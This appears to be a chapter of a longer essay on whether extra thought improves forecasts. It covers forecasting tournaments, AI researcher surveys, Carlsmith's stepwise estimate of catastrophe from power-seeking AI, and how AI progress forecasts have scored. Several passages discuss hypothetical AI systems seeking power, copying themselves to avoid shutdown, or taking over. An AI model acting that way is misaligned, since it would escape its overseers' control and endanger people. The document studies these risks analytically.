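Ezra Karger took a more laborious approach. He compared market prices with the Blind Mode answers of superforecasters who had given sensible probabilities for the stock market and Bitcoin. He then adjusted the results where he strongly disagreed or where later news had made them outdated. He outscored all but four participants across both modes and had placed seventh the year before, so his success was probably not just luck. But his method relied on skill, other people's forecasts and later news as well as extra effort.

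Comparisons with prediction markets have the same problem. In the 2022 contest, markets beat 506 of the 508 participants, all of whom had a five-minute limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022*, Alexander called the comparison unfair because traders could research for as long as they wanted. Yet in 2023, traders on the play-money market Manifold also had no time limit, and their forecasts reached only the 89th percentile, below the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen participants. Metaculus, which gives more weight to people with good records, reached the 99.5th percentile. How a site combines forecasts clearly matters, and these results can't show how much research time adds.

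### Language models that read each other's forecasts

Experiments of this kind are easier to run on language models, because researchers can control what a model reads before each forecast. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The outcomes were already known, but the questions were published after the models' training data ended. The models worked in groups of three. Each member made a forecast, read the whole group's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again.

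Groups contained either one copy of each model or three copies of the same model. The researchers also varied whether group members all received the same background information or each received a different part of it. They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.69.

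| Group | Background information | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Exchanging forecasts improved the scores of mixed groups by about 4%. The improvement was statistically significant only when all members had the same information (p = 0.017). Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without correcting for this, and a strict correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. The gain is also small, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from about 61% to 62%.

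Copies of the same model scored slightly worse after the exchange, though the change could be due to chance. These copies also had a second chance to think, so the gain in mixed groups, if real, probably came from reading a different point of view. Copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes, just as a person's second guess often repeats the error in the first.

More background information did not significantly improve the models' first forecasts either. Schneider and Schramm suspect that the summaries they supplied left out useful detail or made the models overconfident. They did not vary how long a model reasoned before its first forecast, so their experiment doesn't show whether longer reasoning helps. Newer models may respond differently.

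The exchange had no consistent effect on calibration. The models were reasonably well calibrated beforehand, and the curves for the two rounds mostly overlapped. But the 202 questions were split into ten probability bands, with an average of only 20 per band, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

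## Whether longer thought changes estimates of AI catastrophe

AI researchers who have thought more about the subject give somewhat higher estimates. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had given little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines shared the whole sample's 5% median for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had given them "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought had a median of 9%. In an appendix to the journal version, Grace and colleagues also compare the two groups on the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence:

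| Answer | "Very little" or "a little" thought | "A lot" or "a great deal" of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Median for extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 9% |
| Median for an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Gave "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an "extremely good" outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Gave "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |

Several of these figures contradict each other. If 71% of a group give an outcome more than a 10% chance, the group's median must be above 10%, but the appendix puts it at 5%. Both shares for the "extremely good" outcome conflict with their medians too. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the whole sample, in which 38% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. For both figures to be right, only about 3% of the people who answered between "a little" and "a lot" could have given it that high a chance. The shares are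 probably wrong, which leaves the difference between 5% and 9% as the best evidence.

Even that difference doesn't show that thinking raised anyone's estimate, because people who were already worried may have been more likely to think about the subject. Suppose half of a thousand researchers put the risk at 2% and half at 10%, and nobody changes their mind. If 100 of the first group and 200 of the second study the subject closely, the median among those 300 will be 10%, while the median among the other 700 will be 2%. Grace and colleagues also warn about this selection effect.

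Experience in AI research is a poor measure of how much someone has thought about its dangers, and it is associated with slightly less worry. Among respondents who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Researchers have to question the same people before and after they think about the risk to separate the effect of thinking from existing differences between people who choose to think about it and those who don't.

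### Four months of debate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed the same forecasters from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives these two numbers the other way round, but that must be a slip, since Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters who answered the question about extinction from AI.)

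Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the two groups in mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read another team's reasoning before its members made their final forecasts.

Nobody can pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so the organisers tried other rewards. They offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and also predicted accurately what other participants would forecast. The final medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were:

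| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| Experts on nuclear or biological risk | 2% | 1–4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.1–0.75% |

The intervals show how precisely the tournament measured each group's median, and they don't include individual forecasters' uncertainty. The AI experts' interval is wide and slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval. With so few experts, the true ratio between the medians could be much smaller or larger than the eightfold ratio in the table.

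The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into a shared estimate, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Four months of argument barely moved either group's estimates, whereas a change of answer format had moved the public's median 600,000-fold within one survey.

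Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that ideal reasoners who examined the same evidence would have moved closer to agreement. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no outcome will embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

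The first of these findings can be explained without bias, since someone who expects danger only from AI far more capable than today's has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. The second is harder to explain that way, because the worried participants had spent months reading other people's views and still misjudged them. But both findings concern the worried side, and a search for confirming evidence should have affected the sceptics too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups have been about equally accurate on the questions with known outcomes, so their records don't show which was more biased.

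The tournament may also have involved less thought about AI than its length suggests. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, but they had 59 questions to debate. Someone who divided 40 hours evenly would have spent about 40 minutes on each. One participant recalled in a comment on the announcement that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes. By the time teammates replied, usually more than a week later, this person had forgotten most of the reasoning and had to rely on notes.

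Also, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, so the final medians describe only people who were willing to debate extinction for months. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The experts also had much closer ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, than the superforecasters did. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

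For most participants, the extra months produced written reasons but did not change their estimates. The reasons have some value, since readers can at least see which assumptions lead to 0.38% and which to 3%.

### Eight weeks on one disagreement

After the tournament, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's next project was a good test of this idea. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to work only on that disagreement.

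Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the initial gap is not evidence about opinion in general. The project does provide evidence about whether the gap would close.

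In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. It excluded a future in which billions of people live on under AI control.

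| Group | Median hours of work | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

Each group's median moved toward the other's by a fifth of its starting value, which narrowed the gap between them from 250-fold to 167-fold. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4, so they might have made the same change without the debate.

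Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that the disagreement didn't come from a lack of effort or understanding. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A few hundred hours might still have done what 31 or 80 did not, but Alexander's explanation looks much weaker than it did after the tournament.

Some of the project's numbers were quick estimates. The organisers asked for several "flash forecasts" and recommended spending about ten minutes on them. To judge how much care went into a particular figure, a reader needs to know how much time was spent on it, not how long the whole project took.

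### What the two sides disagreed about

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

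The rules of probability explain part of why cruxes are so weak. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030. In one of the report's examples, the discovery would lower this person's estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal the present estimate:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

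A result that would dramatically change someone's mind must therefore be one they consider unlikely. Likewise, a person who expects another 50 hours of thought to raise their estimate should raise it now. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to his own reactions. Progress in AI had made him more worried, although he could have seen much of it coming.

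So it is no surprise that the average estimate stayed roughly the same. If thought were helping, though, we would expect individuals to revise their estimates both up and down, and the two sides to move closer as they shared what they knew. The gap between the two sides hardly narrowed.

Differences about timing explain some of the gap. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sides also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

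These disagreements reflected more general differences. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did to many other large mammals. The concerned also had more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting.

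One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the sceptics' refusal to change their estimates was strong evidence against the concerned group's argument. If a long argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, he wrote, it is probably too weak to overcome the usual unreliability of long arguments about the future. He added that the concerned group had more reason to be biased because, if they are right, their work is some of the most important in history.

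This has some force, but the superforecasters earned their records on questions about the next year or two, where assuming that little will change is usually a good strategy. Those records are weaker evidence about AI catastrophe, where that assumption is in dispute. Another reader suggested that people concerned about AI use longer arguments because they have to explain why the future will differ from the past, while sceptics can simply point to the past. That would explain why the concerned argue at greater length, but it would not make their arguments more reliable.

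The participants mostly gained a better account of why they disagreed during the eight weeks. There is little sign that noise was the main problem, because day-to-day changes in people's estimates could hardly keep one group's estimate at a hundred times the other's.

### An hour with one speaker

A much shorter event changed people's estimates more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed his claims with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. The audience answered the same poll before and after. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

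Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed both polls. Their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change, because 54 of the 89 stayed in the same bracket, 29 moved up and six moved down. People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
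|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figure for experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates, which is too few to show a trend. The brackets are also coarse, so a person who went from 59% to 61% counts as having moved 20 points.

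Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Still, the audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who believes that AI will probably kill everyone. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, though the poll was anonymous. The study had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic, who might have moved newcomers just as far the other way.

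The audience's estimates rose, and so did its average confidence, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose most among people who had known little. Kestin and Soares think people came away with greater clarity. But Oskamp's psychologists also grew more confident as they read more about their patient, though their accuracy hardly improved, so the audience's greater confidence doesn't show that its new estimates were better than the old ones.

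Before the talk, poll respondents who knew a lot about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of respondents who knew little. Both groups had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they were already selected for interest. This fits the idea that interest explains some of the gap between 5% and 9% among AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, though a difference of a few points could easily go undetected in a sample of 89.

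The Harvard event and the 2023 project suggest that time spent matters less than whether people hear something new. An hour could move newcomers' estimates by about ten points because most of what they heard was unfamiliar. By 2023 the concerned experts already knew the arguments and had probably heard the objections too.

### Three rounds of anonymous answers

A Delphi study also gives people time and a chance to revise. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with famous colleagues, and the written reasons help reveal when two people have understood a question differently.

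In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts, over three rounds in late 2025, how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years. The threshold was far lower than extinction. Examples included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion (which a very bad hurricane season can cause), or damage to democracy on a civilisational scale.

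The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate shown for the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With practical precautions in place, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%.

These answers are pessimistic. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 71% likely, even with the precautions. The experts' answers don't imply 71%, because the risks overlap heavily. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. But the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the highest single figure, which is above 10%. It would have been useful to ask the experts for this combined probability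 and compare it with their separate answers.

When experts revise their estimates in a Delphi study, they can correct misreadings, which reduces noise. They can also converge by copying the average, so a smaller spread in the last round wouldn't show that their estimates had become more accurate. Saeri and colleagues say their averages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

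Three rounds don't guarantee much thought about any one number either. For each of 24 risks, the experts also judged which industries and groups were most vulnerable and who should be responsible for reducing the risk. An expert could work for hours and still spend only a minute or two on each probability.

### Splitting the question into steps

People who think hard about AI catastrophe often divide it into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It covers AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see how they could gain power. Carlsmith estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

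| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
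| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith initially estimated the risk at about 5%. In May 2022, a year after he released the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small adjustments are enough to produce an increase this large. Changing the first five probabilities in his calculation to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the result, though none of them moves by more than 12 points.

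The steps don't remove noise and can add to it. If each of six estimates is typically off by 15% of its value, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by about 37%. Carlsmith tested how much his uncertainty mattered by using low and then high values for every step. The result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

Splitting the question into steps has not produced agreement among skilled forecasters either. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and estimate the same steps. Their median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2070 was about 1%. In September 2022 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an outstanding record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first.

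The later date accounts for some of this gap, and a takeover is not quite the same event as an existential catastrophe. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared Samotsvety with the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and warned that differences in definition made it hard to measure how far they disagreed. The reader guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology. If so, that would be a reason to give their estimate more weight, but forecasters who worry about AI are also more likely to study it, which is the same problem as in the AI Impacts survey.

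The clearest benefit of Carlsmith's method is that critics can say which step they reject. Two people might both give a 1% chance of catastrophe, one because they think advanced AI is unlikely by 2070 and the other because they expect it by 2035 but think it will be easy to control. They need different evidence, but you can't tell that from the 1% alone.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

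Critics say an argument with enough steps can make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and so about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

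One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method had a clear weakness. A candidate who had survived the first four stages would have proved stronger than expected, so the chance of surviving the fifth should have been well above 50%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, which avoids the mistake in principle. But it is hard to imagine a world in which four doubtful things have already happened and judge the fifth from there, and people who fail to do so will usually give later steps too low a probability.

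Critics also say that people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. Unsure people do tend to pull their answers towards 50%, as the students in Kolvoort and colleagues' experiment did. If each of six steps is really 90% likely and people say 85%, the product falls from 53% to 38%. But the same tendency raises the estimates for steps below 50%. Suppose that all of Carlsmith's probabilities were five points too close to 50%. The corrected figures would be 70%, 85%, 35%, 70%, 35% and 100%, and their product is still 5.1% because the two effects cancel out.

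Random errors can make a survey's estimate too low even if nobody is biased. This can happen when the survey multiplies each respondent's answers for the steps of an argument and reports the median. Suppose an argument has six steps that are each 50% likely, so the right answer is 1.6%. At every step, a random half of the group says 30% and the other half says 70%. The average of everyone's products will be right, but the median will be only 0.9%, because most people end up too low and a few with several high answers pull up the average. Averaging the group's answers to each step before multiplying would avoid this, as long as the errors at different steps are unrelated.

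A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith set out to estimate only the risk from AI that seeks power, so his 5% excludes, for example, a pandemic that a terrorist group designs with AI. Anyone who quotes 5% as the total risk from AI understates it.

All of these problems can bias an estimate in the opposite direction when someone multiplies the steps to safety instead of the steps to catastrophe. Participants on the concerned side of the 2023 project summarised their view by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If six things must go right and each is 80% likely, the chance of survival is only 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%.

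People can check their estimates by calculating the chance of catastrophe and the chance of survival separately, since the two must add up to 100%. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe from one list of steps and 26% for survival from the other has left 69% unaccounted for, and needs to change at least one step.

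## How AI forecasts have scored on questions since resolved

Only outcomes can show whose forecasts were more accurate, though checking that probabilities add up can expose mistakes. Nobody can yet score the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction, but its participants also forecast events only a few years away. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by the middle of that year. Those questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

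### The tournament's first results

The institute compared people's accuracy in standard deviations, which puts prices, dates and yes-or-no outcomes on one scale. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

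Individual participants failed to beat two rules that anyone could apply in minutes, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains this by noting that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

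AI was where participants most clearly expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
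| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 1.64 and the experts' is 1.17. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.5.

The four bad misses are evidence of one large surprise about the pace of AI more than of four separate errors, because the results had a common cause. Language models that improve at competition problems usually improve at exams too. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they always came together, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest figure in the column. The actual chance implied by their forecasts is somewhere between the two.

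Participants in the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, could have anticipated the surprise. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, a check in mid-2022 had already found that earlier forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and that the actual scores fell in the far tail of their forecasts.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions. A general habit of expecting slow change would explain why they did worse than the experts on AI and better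 on climate technology, and it may be part of the reason the two groups were similarly accurate overall.

### Accuracy and long-term risk estimates

The institute also checked whether participants with better short-run accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Suppose half of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions is luck. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would then show up as about 0.14. Even with all 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.15, so the institute couldn't have distinguished 0.14 from zero. A true correlation of 0.5 would have shown up as about 0.35, which the institute would probably have detected.

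The 38 questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events that don't happen. On such a question, a 1% forecast beats a 3% forecast by only 0.0016 points. On the Olympiad question, where the event did happen, the experts' 8.6% beat the superforecasters' 2.3% by 0.24 points, as much as 150 of those other questions combined. A ranking that depends on a few surprises could easily change with the next one.

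More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Survey milestones checked against events

The AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered much faster, probably in half a minute to two minutes per question. They gave dates for 39 tasks, and some of those dates can now be checked. The survey counted a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could choose to make a system do it and succeed in less than a year, so a task can become feasible before any AI system has done it.

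For each task, Grace and colleagues report the year in which the combined forecast of about 250 people reaches 50%, which may be a year that few of them named. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. Differences of a year or two therefore mean little.

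| Task | Year of 50% chance | Situation by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune an open-source language model | By 2028 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project | By about 2033 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Partly achieved |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | Achieved in September 2026 |

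Finetuning a model means training it further for a particular purpose. The survey required the AI to download a model and improve its score on a chosen test, with a one-sentence instruction as its only human input. The closest published evidence is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that includes finetuning GPT-2, an early language model. A score of 0 means no improvement on the supplied code, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a best score of 1.13 for the end of 2025, though on only five of the seven problems. RE-Bench also supplies starting code, which the survey's wording did not mention. But a lab whose model outperforms experts on problems like these could surely have built a system to handle the shorter instruction within a year.

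Among the tasks that respondents expected AI to do within ten years, the security task came last, according to a chart in the journal version of Grace and colleagues' survey. The AI has to find and patch a flaw in a project with more than 100,000 users, again working from one sentence. By the end of 2025, AI systems solved 82% of Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Cybench tests only finding flaws, and SWE-bench Verified tests mostly ordinary repairs. Still, the survey task combines these two abilities, and AI systems showed both years before the forecast date.

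The most striking task required an AI to take a list of famous unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems, and only one had been solved before 2026. The best-known AI result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November 2026. It does not strictly meet the condition, because Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it together with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

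An earlier result fits the wording much better. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company had put the system to work on all six remaining Millennium problems at once, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Up to 10,000 copies worked on them for about 88 hours, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not expected to solve any of them.

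Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models. That possibility matters more for credit than for the milestone, since every language model learns from human mathematics and the survey excluded only human input after the task had begun.

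The theorem task is harder to judge. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026. That is certainly more than occasional success, but the survey also required the AI to come up with the theorems itself, and people had posed the best-known problems that AI solved in 2026.

### How bad the survey forecasts were

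Respondents gave 2050 as the date by which they saw an even chance of a solution, so a solution in 2026 doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checks earlier AI Impacts forecasts, points out that about half of events should happen before such dates. A better test is how likely respondents thought a solution was by 2026. If they saw the same chance every year, an even chance over 27 years would imply about 7% for the first three. Their actual estimates for those three years may have been lower or higher, but 7% is similar to the probability the tournament's experts gave the Olympiad result.

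Respondents also expected machines to outperform human workers at every task in 2047, and a Millennium solution to come three years later. The two forecasts are consistent, strictly speaking, because no human had solved those problems either. But they suggest that respondents thought famous mathematics would be about the last thing AI would manage, and AI in fact managed it while still far from doing everything else.

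The tasks in the table are not a representative sample of the 39, because they are all done on a computer, while others, such as folding laundry or wiring a house, need a body. The table also doesn't show that AI researchers always underestimate AI progress. For 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had. They evidently thought the 2016 forecasts were too optimistic, though this doesn't prove that those forecasts were wrong.

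People who volunteer public predictions may instead overestimate AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluated a collection of specific predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI's advances. The collection is a convenience sample, and bold claims attract more attention than cautious ones. Even so, adjusting these predictions toward faster progress would have made most of them less accurate.

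### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, runs a yearly survey whose answers can be scored after twelve months. For 2025 it drew 421 people, most of them early in their careers. They were unusually worried, with three quarters giving more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with events:

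| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
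| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The first five forecasts were good. Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast, but a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time if forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low. The revenue forecast was much worse. The survey's starting value was partly out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting value.

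Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to measure calibration.

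Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was not significant. Like the tournament's correlations, this result gives no reason to trust one group over the other.

In an older analysis of its AI questions, the forecasting site Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions and rejected a critic's claim that this was "near chance". The figure counts only one of the two outcomes, so it corresponds to 0.414 on the scale used for the tournament above, where a constant 50% scores 0.5. This is only a little better than guessing, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 71% to one of the two answers on every question would do equally well. Metaculus does not seem to have published a comparable score for 2025 or 2026.

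The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have scored its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as of early December 2026 either, but one of the panel's questions already looks bad for the forecasters. Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks before that deadline. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the best-informed people in the world, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, so the superforecasters were less wrong than he was. One surprise cannot show that 10% was too low, but the superforecasters made their forecast just after seeing an AI solve a Millennium problem.

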